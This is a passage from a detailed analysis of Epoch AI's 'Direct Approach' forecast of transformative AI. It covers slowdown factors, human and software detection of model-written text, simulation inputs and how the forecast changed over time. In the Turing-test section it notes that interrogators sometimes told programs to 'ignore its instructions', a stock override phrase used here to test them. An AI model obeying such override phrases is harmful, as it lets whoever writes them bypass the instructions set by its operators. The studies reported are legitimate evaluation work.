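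The other adjustment lowers the requirement, because the method gives an upper bound and Epoch AI wanted a central estimate. Its interactive model multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between each requirement and 10^25 by 5/7. A requirement of 10^35 becomes about 10^32, close to the centre of Barnett's own estimate. The 80 per cent interval shrinks from 18 orders of magnitude to about 13, but only because of a judgement about how loose the bound is, without any new evidence about horizons or judges.

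### How the width compares with biological anchors

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett criticised Bio Anchors for spreading its probability over 26 orders of magnitude. Before the two adjustments, the 95 per cent interval for the Direct Approach is about 27 orders of magnitude wide. The interval of 18 is narrower because it leaves out a fifth of the probability. A 95 per cent interval is not quite the same measure as Barnett's range, but the Direct Approach clearly did not start out much more precise than Bio Anchors.

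Barnett wrote that his model still had "massive uncertainty" and reduced the true uncertainty only slightly compared with Bio Anchors. He listed as advantages that it had fewer free parameters and that people could test it on ordinary tasks.

Convergence Analysis tested how sensitive the interactive model was to the two polled numbers. The model's median arrival year at the time was 2033. Multiplying both ends of the range for the horizon by ten moved the median to 2057. The default 80 per cent range for the slowdown factor was 6.6 to 433. Narrowing it to 5 to 100 moved the median to 2039, and narrowing it to 2 to 5 moved the median to 2076. Convergence Analysis did not consider any of these settings wildly implausible.

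Measuring the slowdown factor exactly would narrow the 80 per cent interval for compute from 18 orders of magnitude to about 13. This agrees with Barnett and Besiroglu's claim that experiments could remove several orders of magnitude. The remaining 13 come from the horizon, which they suspected was the larger uncertainty. The board-game tests they proposed may not help much with the horizon, because the length of the task is known in a game, but nobody knows whether the relevant length for research is that of a lemma, a paper or the three months of work behind the paper.

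## Experiments on telling model text from human text

The polled slowdown factor was a guess, and Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment that could replace it with a measurement. A volunteer reads a text by either a human or a model, pressing a key to reveal each word, and signals when she is 90 per cent confident about the source. She is paid for stopping early and for being right about 90 per cent of the time, so she gains nothing by guessing at once or by always reading to the end. The researchers want results from people with a lot of practice.

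The slowdown factor is the human judge's average number of tokens divided by the ideal observer's. Repeating the experiment with models of different quality tests the prediction that the factor is constant. The judge's accuracy would also show whether she updates too slowly, misses evidence or misreads it.

The comparison works only if the text is sampled from a plain language model using the model's own probabilities, because the scaling law predicts the loss of that kind of model. Each study below lacks some part of this design. None reports a slowdown factor, so the factors here are rough estimates calculated from the studies' accuracy figures and the Chinchilla law.

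### Revealing the text in steps

The closest substitute for the proposed experiment is an earlier study, *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019). Raters read the first 16 tokens of a passage and judged whether a human or a computer had written it. They then saw twice as much text and judged again, repeating this until they had seen all 192 tokens, or about 140 words. Half of the 300 passages came from the web and half from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). Workers hired online were right about half the time, even on full passages. University students who had first discussed ten examples as a group averaged 71.4 per cent, and the best of them reached 85 per cent or more.

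These raters could not choose when to stop, but their accuracy still shows roughly how much evidence they had gathered. If the evidence comes in many small pieces and the judge correctly reads whatever she notices, then

accuracy = Φ(√(m/2)),

where m is her average evidence in nats and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. One nat gives an accuracy of 76 per cent, and 3.3 nats give 90 per cent. (A judge who can stop early needs only 1.76 nats on average, because she spends less time on the easy texts.)

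When GPT-2 wrote by sampling from all possible tokens, the students were right 71 per cent of the time, which corresponds to about 0.61 nats of evidence. For a model of this size, the published constants and the 2024 replication both give a reducible loss of at least 0.39 nats per token, so the ideal observer would have gathered at least 74 nats. The students' slowdown factor was therefore at least 120, and the factor for a rater who was right 85 per cent of the time would be at least 35. These lower limits are compatible with the poll, which had a median of 53 and an 85th percentile of 290.

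The results support the prediction of a constant factor less well. Ippolito and colleagues also generated GPT-2 text with two kinds of truncation, and they trained a smaller language model, BERT, to classify the same kinds of text. The last column shows the ratio of BERT's evidence to the students'.

| Tokens GPT-2 could pick from | Students' accuracy | BERT's accuracy | Students' slowdown relative to BERT |
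|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 likeliest | 64% | 88% | 11 |
| The likeliest, up to 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% | 1.4 |
| All | 71% | 79% | 2.1 |

The software most easily detected the model text that people found hardest to detect. Truncation removes the strange word choices that people notice, but it also makes the model overuse common words, which software can detect but people rarely notice. The same model can therefore produce very different slowdown factors, depending only on how the program picks tokens.

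In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues turned the task into a game with a reward scheme like the one Barnett and Besiroglu later proposed. Players saw a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. It began as human writing and usually switched to a model's. Players earned five points for stopping at the first model-written sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing if they stopped too early. Over 21,646 rounds, the players, who were students on a university course in artificial intelligence, picked the right sentence 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

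Only the students who had received a detailed guide and whose course credit depended on their scores improved with practice. Students who got credit just for playing did not improve. Barnett and Besiroglu would probably need to both instruct and pay their volunteers before they could treat the volunteers' speed as that of a skilled judge.

Inattention also seems to explain much of the players' poor performance. In some control rounds, the passage switched to a completely different news article, but the players still averaged only 2.75 points out of five. An attentive reader would have noticed the change almost immediately.

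Dugan and colleagues further trained a version of GPT-2 on 500,000 recipes, which cut its perplexity on new recipes from 8.98 to 4.78, a fall in loss of 0.63 nats per token. That is more than twice Chinchilla's whole reducible loss under the published law. According to the detection formula, the model's recipes should have become much harder to identify, but they became slightly easier. However, the program sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 40 per cent of the probability, so the players did not see text drawn from the full distribution whose loss had fallen. The result is still evidence against using loss to predict how detectable a model is under the settings people choose in practice.

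### Untrained readers and GPT-3

OpenAI tested readers on much better models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The researchers gave models of eight sizes the titles and subtitles of 25 news articles and had them write articles of about 200 words. For each model, around 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and model-written articles and rated how likely it was that a machine had written each one. Their accuracy was 76 per cent for the smallest model and 52 per cent for the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. It was also 52 per cent for the largest model when the articles were about 500 words long. Readers spotted a deliberately bad model 86 to 88 per cent of the time, so most of them were making an effort.

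This gives a lower limit on the slowdown factor. The largest model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Under the published law, the ideal observer needs about 6 tokens to tell the text of a model of that size and training from human text. If readers are still near chance after 200 words, or about 267 tokens, their slowdown factor exceeds about 45. With the replication's constants, the ideal observer needs about 9 tokens and the limit falls to 29.

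The true factor must be much higher, because a reader who needed 300 tokens to become 90 per cent confident would already judge correctly about 80 per cent of the time after 267 tokens. The table uses the accuracy formula instead. For the largest model, accuracy is too close to chance for a firm estimate, so the table gives a lower limit based on 54 per cent, the top of the confidence interval for accuracy.

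| Parameters | Readers' accuracy | Slowdown factor, published constants | Slowdown factor, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 76% | 260 | 230 |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 720 | 550 |
| 13 billion | 55% | 3,400 | 2,300 |
| 175 billion | 52% | over 4,100 | over 2,500 |

With the same design and kind of reader, the factor rises more than tenfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of tokens the ideal observer needs only triples. This is probably because scaling removes conspicuous faults, such as repetition, faster than it removes subtle ones. If this pattern continued, the Direct Approach would overestimate the compute needed to fool untrained readers.

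But fooling these readers is weak evidence of competence. At a factor of 4,100, they would need more than 23,000 tokens to identify GPT-3, which is longer than the polled median horizon for automating science. OpenAI's researchers reported that GPT-3 contradicted itself and lost coherence over sufficiently long passages, so readers would probably identify it sooner than tests on short articles suggest. The rate at which readers gather evidence evidently changes over the length of a text, and tests of 200 or 500 words can't show how it changes beyond those lengths.

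*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports similar results. Untrained readers correctly identified the source 57.9 per cent of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9 per cent of the time when it was GPT-3. In the GPT-3 tests, they judged two thirds of the texts to be human, although only half were. Training the readers raised their accuracy on GPT-3 to only about 55 per cent, according to Dugan and colleagues.

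### Readers who know how assistants write

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found that some people are still very good at recognising text from good models. They collected 150 articles of under 1,000 words from American newspapers and magazines, and had three newer models write counterparts with the same titles. The models were GPT-4o and o1-pro from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic.

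Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing labelled 57 per cent of GPT-4o's articles as AI-generated, but also about 52 per cent of the human ones. Five readers who often used them for writing labelled 93 per cent of GPT-4o's articles as AI-generated and about 4 per cent of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles. They received no training or feedback. The researchers had found one of the five by chance and then recruited four more with similar experience. All four did well, so experience is probably what matters, although five people are a small sample.

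The inexperienced readers took unusual words in general as signs of AI, while the experienced ones knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". The inexperienced readers also thought that humans were more likely to write grammatically, when the humans actually made more errors. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, even though their accuracy was close to chance. They misread some of the evidence, as Sempere suspected judges might, so a longer text wouldn't necessarily help them.

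By the accuracy formula, the experienced readers gathered about 5 nats of evidence from an article by GPT-4o. If they could have stopped reading at any point, they would have needed at most about 470 tokens, or 350 words, to reach 90 per cent confidence. GPT-4o's k-performance relative to these readers was therefore less than a tenth of the length of a scientific paper.

GPT-4o has had further training as an assistant and no longer writes like the models the published law describes. Dividing 470 by the 11 tokens that the law gives the ideal observer at 10^25 FLOP is therefore not a valid way to calculate the slowdown factor, though the result, 43, is close to the polled median of 53. In the tests with GPT-4o and Claude, Russell and colleagues also used a setting that makes a model always pick its most likely token. An ideal observer who knew the model and the prompt would recognise such text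 within a few tokens, so the readers' true slowdown factor for it could be much higher than 43.

A factor based on assistants might not apply to plain language models, which only imitate human text. The experienced readers relied most often on overused words, followed by formulaic structures such as vaguely optimistic conclusions. These are habits of assistants, and a plain language model would have fewer of them, so the same readers might take much longer to identify it.

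Prompts can also change which signs a reader finds. In the hardest test, the researchers told o1-pro to write more like a human. The majority vote of the five readers still caught every article, but one reader caught none. She had caught 87 to 100 per cent of the articles in the first three tests but only 17 per cent of o1-pro's ordinary ones, because she took informality as a sign of human writing. No constant slowdown factor fits her results, even though each test used the same kind of article.

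### Conversation

A Turing test lets the judge choose what to ask, so a skilled judge could look for evidence instead of waiting for it. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games with psychology students and online workers as judges. In each game, the judge exchanged messages with a person and a program for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person.

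| Program | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

GPT-4.5 passed for human twice as often when it was told to play a shy 19-year-old who used slang, left out full stops and mostly replied in fewer than five words. Its training and loss were the same with or without this persona. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. How the programs rank in this test depends more on what people expect an AI to sound like than on how well each program predicts human text.

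Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over a real person 73 per cent of the time. A slowdown factor cannot describe this result, because what the interrogators noticed made them less accurate than guessing. Jones and Bergen found that knowing about language models or using chatbots often had no consistent effect on accuracy. The apparent conflict with Russell and colleagues may come from the length of the games. The median game had eight messages, and the habits that Russell's readers relied on have little chance to show in a few very short messages.

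Interrogators were most successful when they said something strange to see the reaction or told the program to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk. Five minutes of small talk is a poor test of whether a model can reason coherently over the length of a scientific paper. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer games and expert interrogators might make the test more demanding.

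### Automatic detectors

Detection software can give a better idea of how much evidence a text contains about whether a model wrote it. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on human passages and similar passages by four language models. The passages ranged from under 50 words to about 1,000, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

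The best detector was Pangram, a commercial product. The Decoder, a news site, reports that it made almost no errors of either kind on texts of 200 words or more. On shorter texts its error rates were generally below 1 per cent, although it missed 2 per cent of one model's restaurant reviews. The other two commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of the longer human texts as model-written but performed poorly on very short ones. The open-source detector was far worse, with error rates of up to 78 per cent on human text, according to BFI's research summary *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

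The reviews were 80 to 130 words long. By the accuracy formula, a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time after 130 words would need about 28 tokens, or 21 words, to reach 90 per cent confidence if it could stop early. The ideal observer would need no more than that, and might need far fewer, because Pangram has to learn from examples what the ideal observer knows exactly. Dividing the number of words a reader needs by the number the detector needs can therefore only underestimate the slowdown factor.

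Later evaluations mostly support these low error rates, at least for text from a single source. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts or on texts by three newer models. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks Pangram first of seven detectors and GPTZero second, and the order stays the same when the texts are of similar length. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests both detectors on essays from before the release of ChatGPT, when no applicant could have used it. Both rarely labelled these essays as AI, but they made more errors when the label "mixed" also counted as an accusation.

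Text from the real world is harder to judge. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and Pangram labelled 108 of these as AI when GPTZero did not. Nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles, so the comparison doesn't show which detector was right. Most detectors also do worse on text that has been deliberately disguised. When Russell and colleagues had o1-pro write articles in a more human way, Pangram caught 90 per cent of them, GPTZero 47 per cent and the open-source detector Binoculars 7 per cent.

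### Whether one factor can cover every judge

Barnett and Besiroglu expected each judge's slowdown factor to stay the same from model to model, though it could differ between a novice and an expert. The experimental evidence is against this. The factor for untrained readers rose more than tenfold with the size of GPT-3, truncation changed the gap between students and software severalfold, and one experienced reader could identify one model's text almost perfectly but could not identify another's. Judges who misread the evidence in a text have no slowdown factor.

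A skilled judge's factor might still be stable enough to use if researchers generated all the text the same way and compared only models from the same family. None of these studies tested skilled judges this way. The students who read GPT-2's text are the best available evidence, but their factor of at least 120 comes from only one size of model.

The definition of k-performance also lets the judge use tools, so a researcher could let her use Pangram. Her factor would then fall sharply, raising the compute requirement. But she would mostly be detecting style, which matters little to whether a model can do science. A judge who reads for errors and weak arguments without software suits the argument for competence better, if she knows the subject.

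The studies of human readers also used short texts. The longest articles were under 1,000 words, less than a quarter the length of an average scientific paper. Russell and colleagues make no claim about scientific papers, and they chose articles that require no specialist knowledge. A short news story would not reveal that a model forgets a definition after ten pages or draws a conclusion that its own data contradict.

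The proposed experiment could be inexpensive. Russell and colleagues paid about $4,900 for nearly 1,800 judgements with written explanations. Several developers have published plain language models of different sizes, whose loss researchers can measure. Testing practised readers on a few of these models, with texts as long as a paper, would cost more per judgement. But finding a constant factor would make the compute requirement considerably less uncertain, and finding one that changed with model size would show that the forecast needs a different formula.

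## From a compute requirement to a date

The polled numbers and the published scaling law give a wide distribution of compute requirements, with a median of about 10^35 FLOP. Epoch AI turns this distribution into dates by simulation. Each simulated run draws one requirement at random, projects how much compute developers can afford each year, and records the first year they can afford the required amount. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 is the share of runs in which that year is 2050 or earlier.

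The simulation works in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra arithmetic. If a new training method reaches the same loss with half the operations, a training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^26. For each year, the simulation multiplies three quantities:

effective compute = dollars spent on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

### The inputs

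Most of the values below come from the main text of the model's write-up. The median spending limit, all the figures for specialised chips, and all the figures in the last two rows follow from distributions in the appendix.

| Input | Central value | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2023 | $61 million | single value |
| Growth in that cost, per year | 196% (midpoint) | 146% to 246% |
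| Largest share of world output that one run can cost | 0.14% | 0.0137% to 1.46% |
| Growth in world output, per year | 1.9% | 0.4% to 4.75% |
| FLOP per dollar in 2023 | 4 × 10^17 | single value |
| Gain from specialised chips, per year | 0.10 orders of magnitude | 0.04 to 0.25 |
| Algorithmic progress in computer vision, per year | 0.4 orders of magnitude | 0.244 to 0.775 |
| Speed of progress in potentially transformative models, relative to vision | 0.66 | 0.36 to 1.24 |
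| Largest possible algorithmic gain | 5.2 orders of magnitude | 2.2 to 12 |

The starting cost is a tentative guess at what GPT-4 cost to train, adjusted for a year's growth. A cost that triples every year would soon exceed world output, so the simulation sets a limit on spending, with a median of about $165 billion in 2023. Spending grows more slowly as it approaches the limit. If the trend alone would give *v* dollars and the limit is *l*, developers spend *l*(1 − e^(−*v*/*l*)). This is almost exactly *v* when *v* is small compared with *l*, and 63 per cent of the limit when *v* equals *l*. The simulation uses the same formula to slow algorithmic progress.

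The simulation calculates operations per dollar by dividing the number of operations a top chip performs in its lifetime by an assumed price of $5,000. It assumes that owners replace a chip after three years when chips improve by 30 per cent a year, but would keep it for twelve if progress stopped. This longer use partly offsets the effect of slower progress on operations per dollar. On top of the general trend, the simulation adds gains from designing chips specifically for AI, up to a factor of 250. Epoch AI bases this limit partly on Google's first specialised AI chip, which was 15 to 30 times faster than the general-purpose chips of its time.

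The estimate of algorithmic progress comes from image recognition, where researchers had measured how much less compute each new generation of methods needed. Epoch's staff guessed that progress towards transformative models would be about two thirds as fast.

The main text and the appendix give different values for two of these inputs. In the appendix, spending grows by 34 to 91 per cent a year, and algorithms improve by 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year before the adjustment for vision. These values date from the model's launch in May 2023, and Epoch AI later replaced them in the main text but not in the appendix. Over five years, the budget grows by a factor of about 230 at the midpoint of the newer spending range, compared with 11 at the midpoint of the older one.

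Two of the appendix's hardware formulas also contain errors. One takes the larger of the specialisation gain and its limit where it should take the smaller, which would give every chip the full 250-fold gain immediately. The other uses the ratio of one year's chip speed to the previous year's instead of the growth rate, which would shorten a three-year lifetime to about ten months. The main text describes both calculations correctly, so the errors may be only in the write-up, but anyone who rebuilds the model from the appendix will get the wrong dates.

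### One run, year by year

Suppose that a simulation run draws a requirement of 10^35 FLOP. The update on past training runs has already made low requirements less likely. In this update, the rate of arrival is proportional to compute to the power 0.3. If the requirement were 10^27 FLOP, the expected number of arrivals would be 0.25 for the one year at 10^25 FLOP, 0.13 for the two years at 10^23 and about 0.01 for the eight years at 10^17. The chance of seeing no arrival would then be e^(−0.39), or 68 per cent, so a requirement of 10^27 keeps 68 per cent of its original weight. A requirement of 10^35 keeps 99.8 per cent, so the update hardly affects this draw.

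The exponent of 0.3 determines how much one learns from a failure, although Epoch AI describes it as merely a matter of smoothing. With an exponent of 1, a requirement of 10^27 FLOP would keep 99 per cent of its weight. The exponent also removes any sharp threshold. In Barnett and Besiroglu's version, the updated distribution gives the chance that transformative AI arrives within a year of training at each level of compute. Even if the required level were known to be 10^30 FLOP, that chance would be 63 per cent at 10^30 and 12 per cent at 10^27.

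The 5/7 adjustment, which allows for the requirement being an upper bound, then lowers it from 10^35 to about 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP.

The table shows this run with the central inputs from the main text. It assumes that chips would improve by 20 per cent a year without specialisation, which makes the total improvement about 50 per cent a year. Algorithmic gains are relative to 2022.

| Year | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic gain | Effective compute (FLOP) |
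|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $60 million | 4 × 10^17 | 1.8 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | $530 million | 9 × 10^17 | 6.3 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | $4.5 billion | 2 × 10^18 | 21 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 2029 | $36 billion | 5 × 10^18 | 72 | 1 × 10^31 |
| 2030 | $89 billion | 7 × 10^18 | 133 | 9 × 10^31 |
| 2031 | $164 billion | 1 × 10^19 | 245 | 4 × 10^32 |

Effective compute first exceeds the requirement in 2031, so this run records 2031. Without the 5/7 adjustment, it would have recorded 2036 or 2037.

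Spending contributes most of the growth up to that point. While spending is far below its limit, effective compute grows about eightfold a year, and an extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by a little over a year. From about 2031, spending can grow only as fast as the world economy, and each order of magnitude takes more than two years. By the late 2040s, algorithms and specialised chips have also reached their limits, and an order of magnitude takes about eleven years.

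This is why the latest version has a median of 2029 but a 90th percentile of 2084. A run with a low compute requirement meets it during the spending boom, while a run with a high one may take decades to meet it or never do so. The boom is also why the latest version gives a 10 per cent chance of arrival by 2025, despite the update against low requirements. By 2025 the central run has reached 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which after the 5/7 adjustment is enough for any requirement originally below about 3 × 10^28.

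### How the forecast changed

Barnett and Besiroglu's report came with a notebook, a program that readers could run and edit online. It did not yet include the update on past training runs. One early reader noticed that it gave about a 12 per cent chance that transformative AI already existed, and only an 11 per cent chance that it would arrive between then and 2027. Barnett replied that he did not yet know how best to make the update, and that 12 per cent was not so bad for a model that derived the compute requirement without considering past training runs. Another reader reported a median arrival date of about 2041.

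The interactive model followed in May 2023. The table shows the published results, with gaps where a source gives no figure.

| Version | Median year | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook, early 2023 | about 2041 | – | – | – |
| Interactive model, May 2023 (Hadshar) | 2036 | – | 70% | 80% |
| Interactive model, as reported in May 2024 (Convergence Analysis) | 2033 | – | – | 79% |
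| Notebook, as reported in May 2024 (Convergence Analysis) | 2054 | 10% | 43% | 83% |
| Interactive model, latest version (Epoch AI) | 2029 | 57% | 85% | 91% |

Epoch AI logged its changes, and those from two dates explain most of the move from 2036 to 2029. On 31 July 2023 it introduced the adjustment for the upper bound, which makes the dates earlier, and replaced its staff's guess about algorithmic progress with the slower estimate from computer vision, which makes them later. On 20 October 2023 it raised the growth rate of spending because it switched from the trend for only the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones. It also raised the range for algorithmic progress, which had been 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year.

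Repeating the single run above with each period's inputs shows how much these changes matter. The launch inputs, without the 5/7 adjustment, give 2036. The July inputs give 2033, and the October inputs give 2031. A run with central inputs need not match the median of thousands of random runs, but these shifts agree fairly well in size and direction with the shifts in the published medians.

Other entries had smaller or less certain effects. In August 2023 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a small percentage of runs. The fix should have made the forecast slightly later. In January 2024 it changed its charts of arrival dates, which had left out runs where transformative AI did not arrive before 2100 and so had made the simulation's results look more certain than they were.

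The results that Convergence Analysis published in May 2024 do not match the log. The October changes should have lowered the median to about 2029 by then, but Convergence Analysis reports 2033. It also describes adjusting the inputs online, a feature that Epoch AI switched off on 5 March, according to the log. Most likely, the results were already several months old when they were published, since a median of 2033 would fit the version in use between July and October 2023.

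However, the 79 per cent chance of arrival by 2100 does not fit that version. The 5/7 adjustment lowers a requirement of 10^42 FLOP, which few runs could ever reach, to about 10^37, which many could. It should therefore have raised the probability of arrival by 2100 well above the launch version's 80 per cent, as it apparently has in the latest version. So it remains uncertain which version produced the 2033 median.

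The change in the notebook's date from about 2041 to 2054 is also unexplained. Barnett said that he was updating the notebook as he found better estimates, and adding the update on past training runs would have made the date later. The ranges that Barnett and Besiroglu give for the notebook's horizon and slowdown factor match those of the interactive model almost exactly, although Convergence Analysis suspected that they differed. They look different only because the report gives the horizon's 15th and 85th percentiles and the interactive model gives an 80 per cent range. Unless Barnett later changed them in the notebook, the gap between the two models' results must come from other parts of the calculation, such as the adjustment for the upper bound.

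### What tournament forecasters' inputs imply

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Some questions were close to inputs of the interactive model, so Hadshar and the institute put the answers into the May 2023 version and left everything else unchanged.

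| | Launch version | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude per year) | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.2 |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Growth in that cost, per year | 34% to 91% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 6.4% to 11% |
| Median arrival year | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
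| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 74% | 66% |

(Hadshar gives the default for algorithmic progress as 0.35 to 0.75 in one table and 0.21 to 0.65 in another. According to Epoch AI's log, the first is the launch value and the second is a later one.)

Spending growth made the largest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Under the single run's assumption about chips, effective compute grows by a factor of about 5.7 a year with the midpoints of the launch inputs, about 2.3 with the experts' inputs and about 2 with the superforecasters'. Because the requirement is ten orders of magnitude away, even small differences in yearly growth have a large effect on the date.

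Some of the forecasters who expected spending to grow slowly thought that the cost of the largest runs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting their budgets, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce the need for spending. Forecasters with higher estimates pointed to competition between rich companies and the possibility of a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The tournament closed in October 2022, before the research behind some of Epoch's inputs was available.

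The comparison is approximate. The tournament's forecasts were about the efficiency of training image classifiers, not language models, and its ranges are 90 per cent intervals, while Epoch's are 80 per cent intervals. The results also varied between runs because the model uses random draws, so Hadshar averaged five runs of the whole simulation for each set of inputs.

The forecasters expected transformative AI much later than their inputs imply. In a survey after the tournament, the experts' median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 16 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 3.75 per cent. With their inputs, the model gives 65 per cent for the experts and 53 per cent for the superforecasters. The survey's definition was also easier to meet than Barnett's, because it required world output to rise 15 per cent, not 30 per cent, above its previous peak. So the disagreement about spending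 and algorithms explains only part of the gap. The forecasters must also have doubted the compute requirement, or the assumption that enough compute brings transformative AI at once.

### Changing the requirement

Convergence Analysis kept the projections fixed and varied the inputs that determine the compute requirement. A longer horizon or a more skilled judge could delay the median by decades, but changes in the other direction had much less effect, and the earliest median it could produce was 2025. Convergence Analysis attributes this to the update on past training runs, which rules out most requirements that developers had already met. The pace of spending also contributes. While spending is growing rapidly, lowering the requirement by an order of magnitude brings the date forward by about a year, but once spending has reached its limit, raising the requirement by the same amount delays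 the date by several years.

Narrowing the range for the slowdown factor barely changes the forecast date if the centre of the range stays the same. The early reader who got a median of about 2041 from the notebook replaced the default slowdown factor with his own estimate of 25 to 75. The median moved to about 2042, and the 75th percentile moved from about 2060 to 2061. An experiment that confirmed a slowdown factor near 50 would therefore remove much of the uncertainty about the judge but hardly change the date.

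The constants in the scaling law have a larger effect. When Convergence Analysis replaced DeepMind's constants in the notebook with those from the 2024 replication, the results changed as follows.

| | DeepMind's constants | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival year | 2054 | 2044 |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Probability by 2100 | 83% | 89% |

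Correcting a fitting error, using the same training runs, thus moved the median ten years earlier. According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch's researchers intended to put the corrected constants into the interactive model, but its latest version still lists the old ones. Updating them would presumably make the model's forecast even earlier, though the shift might be smaller than ten years because its median already falls in the period when spending is growing fast.

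### AI that speeds up its own development

The simulation extends past trends and leaves out any effect AI might have on them. If AI systems took over part of the research on algorithms and chips, or sped up economic growth, effective compute could grow faster than it does under any of the simulation's inputs. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff includes this feedback. Barnett writes in his compute-based framework for Epoch AI that Davidson's model reaches full automation around 2040 with its default settings, and in 2053 without the effects of partial automation.

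One reader of Barnett's first post on the Direct Approach entered both ends of his central range for the compute requirement into Davidson's model. A requirement of 10^30 FLOP gave 2029 and one of 10^35 gave 2044. When the reader assumed that research effort improves algorithms more quickly, the dates became 2027 and 2033. The feedback from partly automated research matters most for high requirements, because it has more time to speed up progress before developers reach them.

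Epoch later built a model of this kind called GATE. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes GATE and Davidson's model as starting from a compute requirement, like Bio Anchors, but allowing automated research to shorten the time needed to reach it. Epoch acknowledges that models without this feedback can overstate the chance of especially long timelines.

### What the forecasters themselves believed

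Epoch AI states that the results are meant to illustrate what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, and are not its authors' all-things-considered views. Barnett's own forecast shows how far an author's views could differ from those results. He published it in May 2023, the month the interactive model came out.

| Forecast | Median year | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
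| Bio Anchors (Epoch AI) | 2052 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Barnett, May 2023 (Epoch AI) | 2045 | 18% | 54% | 78% |
| Interactive model, May 2023 (Hadshar) | 2036 | – | 70% | 80% |
| Interactive model, latest version (Epoch AI) | 2029 | 57% | 85% | 91% |

Barnett's probabilities are closer to those of Bio Anchors, the model he had set out to improve on, than to those of the interactive model. This is because he allowed for things the simulation leaves out, such as regulation, wars, economic crises and the possibility that the whole model is wrong, not because he thought transformative AI would need more compute. He centred his estimate of the compute requirement on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. With the launch inputs, the single run would reach 10^32 FLOP in 2032, more than a decade before his median date. A requirement one standard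 deviation lower or higher would move the run's date to 2028 or 2036.

He also doubted that software would be enough, because most work has a physical component and he had seen little impressive progress in general-purpose robots. In a discussion of his forecast, he said that Davidson's model gave about 2032 for a compute requirement slightly above his own, and he had added about four years to allow for robots. He expected transformative AI within 15 years, barring major delays or disasters.

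Some readers thought Barnett's compute requirement was too high. One argued that training a model to imitate people is an inefficient way to make it capable, and that developers would switch to a better method. This reader thought transformative AI would most likely need about four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, while Barnett's estimate implied seven. Barnett answered that his figure included algorithmic progress. By that measure, GPT-4 was perhaps three orders of magnitude ahead of GPT-3, so transformative AI was only a little more than two jumps of that size away.

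Another reader objected to the near-term probabilities. The first version of Barnett's chart gave only a 2 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, while Davidson's model gave about 28 per cent with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP. Barnett raised his figure to 5 per cent and later to 18, but said his beliefs had changed less than the figures had. He wanted a curve that stayed very low until 2027 and then rose steeply. His drawing tool could not easily produce that shape, so he accepted more probability before 2027 than he thought realistic.

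## What AI systems since 2023 show

Epoch AI last changed the interactive model's inputs in October 2023, so its spending and compute figures for 2025 were forecasts. They can now be checked against later estimates.

### Compute, cost and algorithms

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the model with the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, took 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, and cost $490 million. It got the same cost whether it used the price of renting the chips or their loss of value during the run plus the cost of electricity.

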